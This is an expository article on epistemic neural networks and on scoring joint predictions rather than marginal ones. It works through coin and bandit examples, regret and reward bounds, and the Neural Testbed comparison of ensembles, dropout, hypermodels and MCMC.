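# Epistemic neural networks and the evaluation of joint predictions

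## Marginal predictions, joint predictions and two kinds of uncertainty

An epistemic neural network is a neural network that gives probabilities for several labels together, in a way that separates the uncertainty more training data would remove from the uncertainty that would remain. A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced the term in 2021. Their work belongs to uncertainty estimation, the part of machine learning that studies how far to rely on a model's probabilities. They started from the objection that researchers nearly always judge those probabilities one input at a time.

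A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and outputs a probability for each possible label. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) considers a network that predicts whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. If the network assigns 50 per cent to each, the prediction is consistent with two situations. The drawing may be ambiguous, with half of all people seeing a rabbit, in which case even ten thousand more labels would not change the prediction. Or everyone might give the same answer, but the training data included too few similar drawings for the network to learn which one. In that case, more data would move the prediction towards 0 or 1.

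Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, while aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data one gathers. The distinction depends on what information is available. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the landing better than chance. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features of each input can shrink uncertainty that looked irreducible. So "more data" in these definitions has to mean more examples of the same kind, with the same features measured.

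### Two coins

A marginal prediction is a probability distribution over the label of one input. A joint prediction assigns a probability to every combination of labels for several inputs. The number of inputs is τ, and τ = 1 is the marginal case. Inputs may repeat, and the simplest joint prediction covers the same input twice, such as the labels two random people would give the same drawing.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, strip the problem down to two coins. One is fair, and the person predicting knows it. The other always lands the same way, but which way is unknown, and heads and tails are equally likely candidates. Call it the fixed coin. For a single flip, the right prediction is 50 per cent heads for either coin. For two flips of the fair coin, the joint prediction is:

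| Fair coin | Second flip heads | Second flip tails |
|---|---|---|
| First flip heads | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First flip tails | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For two flips of the fixed coin it is:

| Fixed coin | Second flip heads | Second flip tails |
|---|---|---|
| First flip heads | 0.5 | 0 |
| First flip tails | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row and column in both tables adds up to 0.5, so the marginal predictions agree. The predictions for the second flip differ once the first has been observed. The probability of a second head given a first is the probability of two heads divided by the probability of a first head. For the fair coin this is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, so the first flip doesn't change the prediction for the second. For the fixed coin it is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for the fixed coin. "Always heads" and "always tails" each start with probability 0.5, and they assign the observed head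 probabilities of 1 and 0 respectively, so after one head "always heads" has probability 1.

The zeros in the fixed coin's table come from multiplying the probabilities of the flips under each candidate bias before averaging over the candidates. Two heads have probability ½ × (1 × 1) + ½ × (0 × 0) = 0.5, and a head followed by a tail has probability ½ × (1 × 0) + ½ × (0 × 1) = 0. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so their dependence comes from not knowing it. A conventional network has no candidates to average over, so its only joint prediction is the product of its marginals. When each marginal is 50 per cent, that product is always the fair coin's table.

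### Scoring ten flips

Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a prediction assigned to the outcome. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A prediction of 50 per cent for one flip of either coin has a log loss of ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

If the fixed coin is flipped ten times, it lands heads every time or tails every time. Multiplying the marginals gives each of these two sequences a probability of 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1024, for a log loss of 10 ln 2, or about 6.93 nats. The correct joint prediction gives each a probability of one half, for a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference*, explain such gaps with the chain rule of probability, by which joint log loss equals the sum of one-step losses, each conditioned on all earlier outcomes. Under the correct joint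 prediction, the loss is ln 2 on the first flip and zero on the other nine. Under the product of marginals, it is ln 2 on every flip, because earlier outcomes never change the next prediction.

The joint score also penalises the opposite mistake of applying the fixed-coin belief to a fair coin. That belief gives probability zero to 1022 of the 1024 possible sequences, so the log loss is infinite if any of them occurs. Two agents can also agree on single tosses and disagree on sequences when the probability of heads is not 50 per cent. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares an agent that takes a coin's chance of heads to be 2/3 with an agent that puts probability 2/3 on "always heads" and 1/3 on "always tails". Both give a single tail a probability of 1/3, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1/59,049, while the second gives them a probability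 of 1/3.

The benchmark for the lowest achievable loss is the posterior predictive, the prediction that exact Bayesian inference would make from the training data. The KL divergence, Σ P(y) ln [P(y)/Q(y)], is the expected extra log loss from using a distribution Q when P is true. For ten flips of the fixed coin, the product of marginals has an expected log loss 9 ln 2 (about 6.24 nats) higher than the posterior predictive, while for one flip the difference is zero.

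Papers use two baselines, which give different scores. Wen and colleagues measure KL divergence from the posterior predictive, so a perfect score is zero. *The Neural Testbed* measures it from the prediction of someone who already knows how the labels are generated. The best possible forecast for the fixed coin scores ln 2 on that scale, because nobody can know the first flip in advance. The two scales differ by a constant that doesn't depend on the model, so they rank models identically. The posterior predictive is unavailable for real data, so researchers use joint log loss, which ranks models the same way and can be computed from the model's predictions and the labels alone.

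Kirsch and colleagues argue that marginal log loss is still the right score for a model that does not update on new data after training. Joint log loss instead measures how well a model's predictions would adapt as it observes outcomes.

### Calibration on single flips

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives events a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of them happen. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

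Suppose half of a thousand unmarked coins always land heads and the other half always land tails. If each coin is given a 50 per cent chance of heads and flipped once, half land heads, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated. A thousand fair coins would give about the same result. Using more coins would not distinguish the two sets, because one flip per coin gives an even random mix of heads and tails in either case. If each coin is flipped twice, however, every fixed coin lands the same way both times, while about half the fair coins give one head and one tail.

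Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that calibration only requires a prediction to be right on average over the inputs that the model cannot distinguish, so it may be far off for individual inputs. They also prove that a model with calibrated predictions for *pairs* of labels yields the right variance for the true probabilities within each such group of inputs. For a coin, this variance is the joint probability of two heads minus the product of the marginals. That gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the fixed coin, which is the variance of a bias that is 0 or 1 with equal chance.

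The same ambiguity arises with real data. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50 per cent chance that an X-ray shows a bone in need of a cast. The scans that get this prediction may all be borderline, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model lumping them together. Telling these possibilities apart requires independent labels from two doctors for each scan. A second label is not always available, since a health outcome, for example, happens only once per patient. The X-ray case also differs slightly from the fixed coin. One flip resolves ignorance about the coin, but if the model cannot distinguish the scans, more scans with one label each may never fix the problem. Both kinds of uncertainty count as epistemic in this literature.

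### Attempts at a single number

Many researchers prefer to give each input a single epistemic score instead of comparing whole tables. The popular method uses entropy, which is the expected log loss of a prediction when its probabilities are correct. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the candidate predictions is the aleatoric part, and the difference between them is the epistemic part. The total is ln 2 for both coins, but it is all aleatoric for the fair coin and all epistemic for the fixed coin, because each candidate prediction for the fixed coin is certain and so has zero entropy.

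That works for coins, but the definitions are disputed. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use a belief just like the fixed coin's to show how much the definitions differ. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if measured by how much the candidates disagree, but close to minimal if measured by how many candidates are left, since only two remain. They also report experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates for the same inputs had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates carried nearly the same information. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that with finite data the entropy remainder only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and this estimate can be badly wrong.

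Joint log loss avoids much of this disagreement because it needs only the probability a model assigns to a set of labels and the observed labels, not an agreed formula for epistemic uncertainty.

### Bayesian neural networks and ensembles

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each weight. Training data updates the BNN's prior distribution to a posterior. To make a joint prediction, we draw one set of weights from the posterior, use it for all the inputs, multiply the resulting probabilities, and average over many draws, as with the fixed coin. However, computing the posterior exactly is intractable even for small networks. Sampling methods approach it given enough computation, but in *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues found that the sampler with the best joint predictions needed orders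 of magnitude more computation than its competitors on a toy problem. Other approximations need less computation. One fits a separate bell curve to each weight, and another, dropout, switches off random units at prediction time. Researchers have long disagreed about how closely these approximations match the true posterior.

Ensembles are cruder and more popular. The standard version, described in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), trains several networks with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Each network is a particle, and researchers read disagreement among the particles as epistemic uncertainty. Two particles are enough for the fixed coin, one giving heads probability 1 and the other 0. Multiplying within each particle and then averaging gives the fixed coin's table, but averaging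 first gives the fair coin's, because it discards the disagreement between particles. Each added particle increases the compute needed for training and prediction, and Osband and colleagues note that practical ensembles often stop at ten or fewer. Ten particles can represent only ten candidate explanations of the data. Particles can also agree on a wrong answer. Johnson and colleagues show an ensemble whose members, given plenty of data, all converge on the same one because none of them could fit the pattern.

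### The DeepMind papers and a contemporary

The case for judging models by joint predictions comes largely from Ian Osband, Zheng Wen, Benjamin Van Roy and colleagues at DeepMind, in papers from 2021 onward. Wen and colleagues proved that relying on marginal predictions alone can lead to bad decisions. *The Neural Testbed* provided a benchmark, and *Epistemic Neural Networks* introduced the epinet, a small add-on network meant to give the benefit of a large ensemble with a fraction of the computation.

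In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) also measured how well Bayesian models estimate the correlation between predictions at different inputs, in regression, where the output is a number. Dropout ranked worst on average of the seven methods they compared on eight standard datasets, although it did well on marginal likelihood. They rejected plain joint likelihood as a score because the marginals determined it almost entirely in their experiments, partly because inputs drawn at random tend to lie far apart and have little bearing on one another. Instead, they gave every model the same reference means and variances, so that only the correlations could affect the score.

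The DeepMind team replied in *The Neural Testbed* that joint likelihood does add information beyond marginals, and demonstrated this in classification with two-dimensional inputs. But the objection held for higher-dimensional inputs. In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) found that scores on randomly drawn test inputs stop distinguishing good joint predictors from bad ones as the dimension grows. They proposed dyadic sampling, which scores predictions on batches made by repeating two randomly chosen inputs.

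## Why some decisions need joint predictions

A lower joint log loss is worth pursuing only if it leads to better decisions. Wen and colleagues argue that it does, and their simplest example is a service that recommends films. The service picks two films out of four and succeeds if the user likes at least one of them. Users come in two types, A and B, in equal numbers, and the service cannot tell them apart. These are the chances that a user likes each film:

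| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Type B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Type unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The bottom row contains the marginal predictions, which favour films 3 and 4. A user of either type has a 0.27 chance of disliking one of these films and a 0.5 chance of disliking the other, so the pair fails with probability 0.27 × 0.5, or about 13.5 per cent. Films 1 and 2 have lower marginals but almost never fail as a pair, because each type is nearly certain to like one of them. (The ones and zeros in the table are very slightly rounded.)

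Multiplying the marginals ranks the pairs in the wrong order. It gives films 1 and 2 a 25 per cent chance of failure, against about 15 per cent for films 3 and 4. Multiplying would be correct if we knew the user's type, because a user of known type has independent opinions of different films. As with the fixed coin, not knowing the type makes the opinions dependent, so a user who dislikes film 1 almost certainly likes film 2.

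Wen and colleagues admit that they are labouring an obvious point with this example. The conclusion also depends on what counts as success. If the service wanted users to like as many of the two films as possible, the marginals would be the right basis for choosing, because users would like an average of 1.23 films if shown films 3 and 4, but only 1 if shown films 1 and 2.

### Exact marginals, random decisions

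Films 3 and 4 are still a decent choice, but Osband and colleagues prove in an appendix to *Epistemic Neural Networks* that a model can have perfect marginals and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses. They consider any decision in which someone picks an action, τ labels then appear, and the action and labels together determine a reward between 0 and 1.

In their construction, each label y_t is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and all τ labels are the same, like repeated flips of the fixed coin. An action a is also a list of τ signs, and the reward is

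1 − (Σ a_t y_t / τ)².

The reward is highest, at 1, when the action matches exactly half of the labels. Because the labels are all equal, an action with as many plus signs as minus signs always achieves this for any even τ.

A decision-maker who multiplies the marginals treats the labels as independent, and so can't identify these actions. If the labels were independent, the square of Σ a_t y_t would average τ, because each of the τ squared terms equals 1 and the cross terms average zero. Dividing by τ² gives 1/τ. All 2^τ actions therefore appear to earn 1 − 1/τ, and the decision-maker has no reason to prefer any of them. An action picked at random does earn 1 − 1/τ on average.

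For τ = 2, the actions (+, −) and (−, +) earn 1, while (+, +) and (−, −) earn 0. A random pick earns 0.5 on average, so an agent that knows only the marginals loses half of the available reward. Such an agent does no better than random at any τ, but the gap between random and optimal reward falls to 0.1 with ten labels and 0.01 with a hundred, at which point random guessing is nearly optimal.

In another respect, the theorem understates the danger. The action of all plus signs always earns 0, but under the product of marginals it has the same expected reward as every other action. The published result assumes that the decision-maker breaks this tie at random. A tiny bonus for choosing all plus signs would make the decision-maker choose that action and lose almost the whole reward, however large τ is.

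### How much loss a small joint error allows

For every decision of this form, if someone picks the action that looks best under a model's joint prediction, their expected reward is at most √(2 × joint KL) below what they could achieve by knowing the posterior predictive exactly. The joint KL is the model's expected KL divergence from the posterior predictive over the τ labels.

The proof is short. Write P for the posterior predictive and Q for the model's joint prediction. Let a* be the best action under P, and let â be the best action under Q, which is the one the decision-maker takes. We can get from the expected reward of a* under P to that of â under P in three steps:

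- Evaluate a* under Q instead of P.
- Switch from a* to â while still using Q. This cannot lower the expected reward, because â is the best action under Q.
- Evaluate â under P instead of Q.

Only the two changes of distribution can lose anything. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, each changes the expected reward by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2), and twice √(KL/2) is √(2 KL). This covers one training set and one batch of inputs. Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average, extends the result to the expected KL. (The proof that Wen and colleagues print omits the change from Q back to P. But it allows √(2 KL) for the change from P to Q alone, which is twice what that step needs, so the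 result stands.)

The guarantee applies broadly, but it is weak. Even a joint KL of 0.02 nats allows a loss of 0.2, a fifth of the reward range. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 requires a joint KL of at most 0.00005 nats. At 0.5 nats the bound reaches 1, the largest loss possible. Errors also accumulate over labels by the chain rule, so an excess of 0.01 nats per label adds up to 0.1 nats over ten labels and allows a loss of 0.45.

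The bound is also a worst case over all reward functions, so a model with a lower joint KL has a better guarantee but may do worse on a particular decision. On real data, we can use joint log loss to determine which of two models has the better guarantee, but not how good either guarantee is.

### Bandits, regret and Thompson sampling

So far the decision-maker has acted only once. Ignorance does more harm when each action determines the information available for later decisions. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses among K actions, or arms, and after each choice sees only that arm's reward. In the version that Wen and colleagues study, arm k gives a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability p_k and otherwise 0. The agent has to balance exploration, trying arms to learn about them, against exploitation, using the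 arm that looks best.

Regret is the expected reward the agent gives up by not always playing the best arm. Over T steps, it is the sum of the differences between the best arm's probability of giving a reward and the chosen arm's probability, averaged over the environments the agent considers possible. The average loss per step stays constant if regret grows in proportion to T, and shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly.

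Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a simple way to explore. At each step the agent draws one candidate set of probabilities from its posterior, plays the arm that is best under that draw, and updates its posterior on the reward. It therefore plays each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best, which is why Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, also call it probability matching. The agent occasionally tries an arm that might be excellent, and drops it once no plausible candidate makes it the best.

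Wen and colleagues use a bandit with one unknown arm to show what goes wrong without joint predictions. The agent knows that K − 1 of the arms give a reward half the time. The last arm either always gives a reward or never does, with equal probability. The marginal prediction is therefore the same for every arm, a 50 per cent chance of reward. The best plan is to try the last arm immediately, since one pull reveals which kind it is. The regret from that pull is 0.5 if the arm never gives a reward and zero if it always does, so the expected regret is 0.25.

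An agent that uses only marginal predictions can't identify the unknown arm, so it chooses at random and takes K pulls on average to find it. If the arm always pays, each earlier pull of another arm adds 0.5 to the regret. The expected regret is K/4, or 25 for a hundred arms. Exact Thompson sampling draws "always pays" half the time, so it tries the arm within about two steps on average. Its expected regret is 0.5 for any number of arms. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) uses this example again to argue that an approximation to Thompson sampling is only as good as its joint predictions.

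Using only marginals can also make an agent explore too much. In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) consider one arm with noisy rewards of unknown average and another whose reward is always 0. They prove that if Thompson sampling relies only on predictions of the next reward, its regret can grow in proportion to T. Suppose the noisy arm's rewards have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. After many pulls the agent knows the average almost exactly, but a single simulated reward still falls below 0 about 16 per cent of the time. Each time this happens, the agent plays the other arm and loses 1 on average.

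The remedy is to simulate a long run of future rewards and average them. Averaging cancels the noise, so the averages vary between runs only because of uncertainty about the arm itself. In a simulated two-armed bandit over 100 steps, Mittal and colleagues used the same trained models to simulate either one reward at a time or a long run, and found up to 60 per cent less regret with long runs. The models already contained the joint information, but the agent that simulated one reward at a time did not use it.

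### A regret bound from joint predictions

Wen and colleagues also prove that good joint predictions are enough for good exploration, using a variant of Thompson sampling that works with any model able to simulate rewards jointly. At each step, the model simulates τ rounds in which every arm pays out once. The algorithm works out what someone with the original prior would believe after seeing only those simulated rounds, draws one candidate set of probabilities from that belief, and plays its best arm. If the model's joint prediction of the τ rounds has an expected KL of at most ε from the posterior predictive at every step, then

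Regret(T) ≤ √(½ K T ln K) + T × K/√(2τ) + T × √(2ε).

The term √(½ K T ln K) is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling. It grows with the square root of T, so its contribution per step shrinks as T grows. The term with K/√(2τ) accounts for simulating only a finite number of rounds. The τ simulated rewards determine each arm's probability only to within roughly 1/√(2τ), and the proof adds up this error over the K arms. The term with √(2ε) accounts for the model's joint error and again comes from Pinsker's inequality.

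With ten arms and 10,000 steps, the regret bound for exact Thompson sampling is about 339, or 0.034 per step. Keeping the simulation error to 0.1 per step requires τ = 5,000 rounds, and an ε of 0.002 adds another 0.06 per step. The model would then have to predict 50,000 simulated rewards jointly with a total error of 0.002 nats, which is extremely hard for a neural network.

Wen and colleagues say the result shows that predictions on the order of K steps ahead are sufficient. That reading is generous, because with τ = K the simulation error alone is √(K/2) per step, which is at least 1 for any bandit with two or more arms, and no agent can lose more than 1 per step. τ has to grow with the square of K to keep this error fixed. The theorem is better read as a link between joint error and regret than as a guarantee for any trained model. The algorithm can also require a lot of computation,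 because drawing a candidate from the belief is hard in general. Wen and colleagues suggest using the average of the simulated rewards instead and conjecture that a similar bound holds.

Other results suggest that the two terms that grow in proportion to T are at least partly real, and not just an artefact of the proof. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, showed that even a small constant error in the posterior can make regret grow linearly, by causing too little exploration or too much. The direction in which the error is measured matters as well as its size, because KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) gives a worst-case example in which the KL divergence in one direction stays below any chosen threshold and regret is still linear. Bounding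 it in both directions makes slower growth possible. Joint log loss controls only one direction, so a good score does not rule out such cases, though the example doesn't show that they are typical.

Later work made the condition easier to check. Zhang and colleagues train a model on complete records of past tasks, such as earlier days of news recommendation, and use it to simulate the missing outcomes of the current one. Their bound on regret per step includes a penalty of √(2 × excess loss). The excess loss is the gap between the model's loss in predicting sequences of outcomes and the lowest possible loss, and by the chain rule this gap is a joint KL. Developers can try to reduce it on past data before the agent acts, whereas ε in the earlier bound has to stay small for every history the agent produces. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), an earlier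 paper by the same group, contains a more general result. For any way of choosing actions, regret in the real environment is at most the regret in an environment that matches the model, plus a penalty for excess loss.

The penalty in Zhang and colleagues' bound does not shrink over time either, and they argue that this is unavoidable in general. If a model underestimates the probability that the best arm is best, the agent rarely tries that arm and so rarely sees the evidence that would correct the mistake.

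Agents can explore without good joint predictions. Phan and colleagues found that for some kinds of posterior error, a small amount of forced exploration reduces regret even when the error is large. In the bandit with one unknown arm, random choices also find the arm eventually, though the number of tries needed grows with the number of arms. This is evidence against Wen and colleagues' conclusion that accurate joint predictions are *necessary* for good performance. The examples support the narrower claim that agents with good joint predictions can explore with far less waste.

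### Learning one example at a time

Wen and colleagues also consider a learner that, unlike a bandit agent, has no influence over what data it sees. Examples arrive one by one, the learner predicts each label before seeing it, and only these marginal predictions count towards its score. After each label, it computes new parameters from its old parameters, the latest example and the time step. It cannot go back to earlier data.

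A learner that updates its predictions as data arrives needs joint information. Suppose it observes flips of many coins in no fixed order, and each coin's probability of heads is initially equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It has seen one coin land heads 500 times in 1,000 flips and has never seen another coin flipped. The correct prediction for both is a 50 per cent chance of heads. If each coin now lands heads, the correct prediction barely changes for the first coin but rises to two thirds for the second. A learner that had stored only "50 per cent" for each coin could not make both updates.

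Suppose that from step t onwards the learner's marginal predictions have a total expected KL divergence of at most ε nats from the posterior predictive. Then, by the theorem, its parameters at step t must retain all but at most ε nats of the information that the data so far contains about the remaining labels taken jointly. This again follows from the chain rule, because the learner's one-step losses add up to a joint loss.

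Wen and colleagues conclude that such a learner must be able to generate accurate joint predictions, but the theorem requires only that the parameters contain the information in some form. A learner that stored every example in its parameters would satisfy it. A conventional network might also hold the information in its weights without producing a joint prediction. The result matters most for learners with fixed memory, which cannot keep everything. It does not apply to a model that nobody updates after training, for which Kirsch and colleagues defend marginal log loss.

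### When marginal predictions are enough

If the reward depends on only one label, a joint prediction adds nothing. The bound on lost reward then holds with τ = 1, and its KL term is the marginal KL. Many common uses of a classifier have this kind of reward, such as abstaining, where the model passes a case to a person unless it is confident enough to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and passing the case on earns 0.8. The model should answer whenever its top label has a probability above 0.8, whether the remaining uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. Showing a user how likely a single answer is to be right also requires only a marginal prediction, and calibration is a sensible way to test that prediction.

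Marginals also suffice when the reward is a sum of separate rewards, one for each label, and the decision-maker fixes every action before seeing any labels. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however strongly the labels depend on one another. This is why films 3 and 4 were the right choice for a service that counts liked films. A hospital can likewise add up its patients' individual probabilities to estimate how many will need a bed. But it needs a joint prediction to estimate the chance of running out of beds, because that chance depends on how likely it is that many patients will need one at the same time.

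A bandit agent's total reward is also a sum over steps, but its actions are not fixed in advance. Each reward can change the next choice, so marginals are not enough. They can also be insufficient for a single bet. If a correct guess about a coin flip pays 1, the guess is worth 0.5 for either the fair coin or the fixed coin. Seeing another flip first adds nothing for the fair coin but raises the value of the guess to 1 for the fixed coin. A marginal is therefore enough to choose between heads and tails, but not to decide how much to pay for the extra flip. Marginals also stop being enough for abstaining if the person's answers go back into the training data, because the choice of which cases to pass on then affects what the model learns.

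The distinction between joint and marginal predictions matters less as data accumulates. Mittal and colleagues show that when the marginals are exact, treating future labels as independent increases the expected log loss by the amount of information those labels carry about one another. They work out the case of noisy measurements of an unknown average. If the initial uncertainty about the average has the same variance as the noise, treating the next ten measurements as independent adds about 2.3 nats before any data arrives, but only about 0.002 nats after a hundred measurements. By the bound on lost reward, ignoring the dependence among those ten measurements could then reduce the reward of any decision about them by at most about 0.06.

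## The Neural Testbed: equal marginal scores, unequal joint scores

The coin and bandit examples use beliefs invented for illustration, so they don't show whether trained networks get joint predictions wrong in practice. To find out, Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed, an open-source benchmark of small artificial classification problems. They call it a sanity check. A bad score on problems this simple suggests a flaw in the method, though a good score is no great achievement.

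### Random networks as the source of data

Each problem starts with a neural network that has random weights and is never trained. The network takes two numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution as input, and has two hidden layers of 50 units and one output for each of two classes. The benchmark divides the outputs by a number called the temperature, converts them into probabilities, and samples labels from those probabilities.

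The temperature controls how noisy the labels are. Suppose the two outputs differ by 0.1. At a temperature of 0.01, the likelier class has a probability above 0.9999. At 0.1 its probability is 0.73, and at 0.5 it is only 0.55. The benchmark combines these three temperatures with seven training-set sizes between 1 and 1,000 examples. Scoring a method on one combination takes five steps:

1. Draw a random network and use it to label a training set.
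2. Train the method on that set.
3. Draw τ new inputs and label them with the same random network.
4. Compute the probability p that the random network gives to those τ labels, and the probability q that the trained method gives to them.
5. Record ln(p/q).

The average of ln(p/q) over many batches estimates the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the method's predictions. Osband and colleagues use ten random networks per combination and 1,000 batches per network, with τ = 1 for the marginal score and τ = 10 for the joint score. They compute q by averaging over candidate models drawn from the method, as with the fixed coin.

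The testbed uses synthetic data because the fourth step requires p, which nobody knows for a real photograph. Synthetic problems are also unlimited, so researchers can't gradually overfit their methods to one fixed test set. Because the distribution of problems is known, exact Bayesian inference with that distribution as the prior is a common target for the approximate methods.

As with the fixed coin, even exact inference would not score zero. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, split the score into two parts. One is the KL divergence from the posterior predictive, which a better method could reduce. The other is the information the test labels add about the random network beyond the training data, and it is the same for every method.

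The bound on lost reward, √(2 × joint KL), applies only to the reducible part of the score, and the benchmark doesn't show how large that part is. Applying the bound to the whole score tells us nothing, because even the best joint score in the comparison below, 0.947, gives a bound of 1.38, and the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. The difference between two methods' scores is more useful, since the irreducible part is the same for both and cancels.

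### Seven methods compared

Osband and colleagues tested a plain network and six methods that represent uncertainty:

| Method | How it works | Accuracy | ECE | Marginal KL | Joint KL (τ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Trains one network of the same shape as the random ones | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | Trains up to 100 networks from different initial weights | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
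| Dropout | Switches off random units to get each candidate | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | Fits a separate bell curve to each weight | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | Learns a linear map from a short random vector to a full set of weights | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | Adds a fixed random network to each ensemble member | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
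| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | Adds noise to training and saves networks along the way as posterior samples | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single plain network does about as well as the other methods on accuracy, ECE and marginal KL. It even has the best ECE, while the ensemble with prior functions has the worst. On the joint score, however, that ensemble beats the plain network by 26 per cent, hypermodels beat it by 19 per cent, and MCMC beats it by 31 per cent. Ordinary ensembles, dropout and Bayes by backprop all score within 2 per cent of the plain network.

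A plain network treats the ten labels as independent, and they are independent once the random network is known. Its joint KL should therefore be ten times its marginal KL, or about 1.29. The reported 1.367 is 6 per cent higher, presumably because of sampling error, so small differences in the last column mean little. The joint scores for ordinary ensembles, dropout and Bayes by backprop are also slightly more than ten times their marginal scores, so these methods do about as well as if they ignored the dependence between labels. MCMC's slightly better marginals can explain only about 0.07 nats of its 0.42-nat lead over the plain network, and the rest comes from capturing that dependence.

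MCMC can't do better than exact inference, so its 0.42-nat lead means that the plain network's reducible error, its distance from the posterior predictive, is at least 0.42 nats. At that distance, the bound allows a loss of 0.92 on a decision about ten labels, so it guarantees almost nothing.

The near-tie in ECE surprised Osband and colleagues, because work on standard datasets has often improved calibration. They suggest two explanations: they did not tune the methods for ECE, and the trained networks have the same architecture as those that generate the data.

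Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to distrust dropout in particular. They prove that if the dropout rate and the weight penalty are fixed, duplicating the whole training set does not change the spread of a dropout network's predictions. Its predictions about a coin would be as spread out after a thousand heads in a row as after ten. They concede that the result is somewhat contrived, and it doesn't strictly apply to the testbed, where the weight penalty varies with the amount of data.

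### Prior functions and bootstrapping

An ordinary ensemble relies only on random starting points to make its members disagree. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that in linear regression with a weight penalty, every member converges to the same single best solution, so the ensemble represents no uncertainty. Neural networks have many solutions, so different starting points produce some variety, but not much on the testbed. When Osband and colleagues plotted individual members, those of an ordinary ensemble had similar boundaries between the classes. Members with prior functions had very different boundaries, even though the two ensembles' average predictions mostly agreed.

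The 2018 paper introduced prior functions for agents that learn by trial and error. If such an agent has never received a reward, every member of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, leaving no reason to explore. The remedy is to train each member as follows:

1. Make a randomly perturbed copy of the training data. This is bootstrapping. In regression, one can add noise to the labels. In classification, one can give each example a random weight, such as 0 or 2 with equal probability.
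2. Draw a network with random weights and freeze it. This is the prior function.
3. Train a second network so that the *sum* of the two networks fits the perturbed data.
4. Use the sum to make predictions.

Near the training data, the second network learns to compensate for the prior function's output, so the members make similar predictions. Far from the data, training doesn't force the network to compensate, so the members' predictions still differ.

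A small example shows why this is more than a trick for adding variety. Suppose we want to estimate a number w, our prior for w is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and we have n measurements of w with noise of variance 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior variance of 1/(n + 1). In the ensemble version, each member draws a value w₀ from the prior, adds fresh noise of variance 1 to every measurement, and fits a correction to w₀ with a squared penalty on its size. The member's estimate is then

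(w₀ + sum of the perturbed measurements) / (n + 1).

Across members, w₀ contributes 1/(n + 1)² to the variance of this estimate and the perturbed measurements contribute n/(n + 1)². These sum to 1/(n + 1), which is the posterior variance. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that the procedure gives exact posterior samples for any linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks.

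The example also shows why prior functions matter most when data is scarce. They produce all of the disagreement between members before any measurements, half of it after one measurement, and 1 per cent after 99. On the testbed, too, prior functions improved joint scores mainly for small training sets, and with two-dimensional inputs even 100 examples may be plenty. Dwaracherla and colleagues also ran a version with 100-dimensional inputs, where an ordinary ensemble trained on few examples scored close to a method that always predicts 50 per cent.

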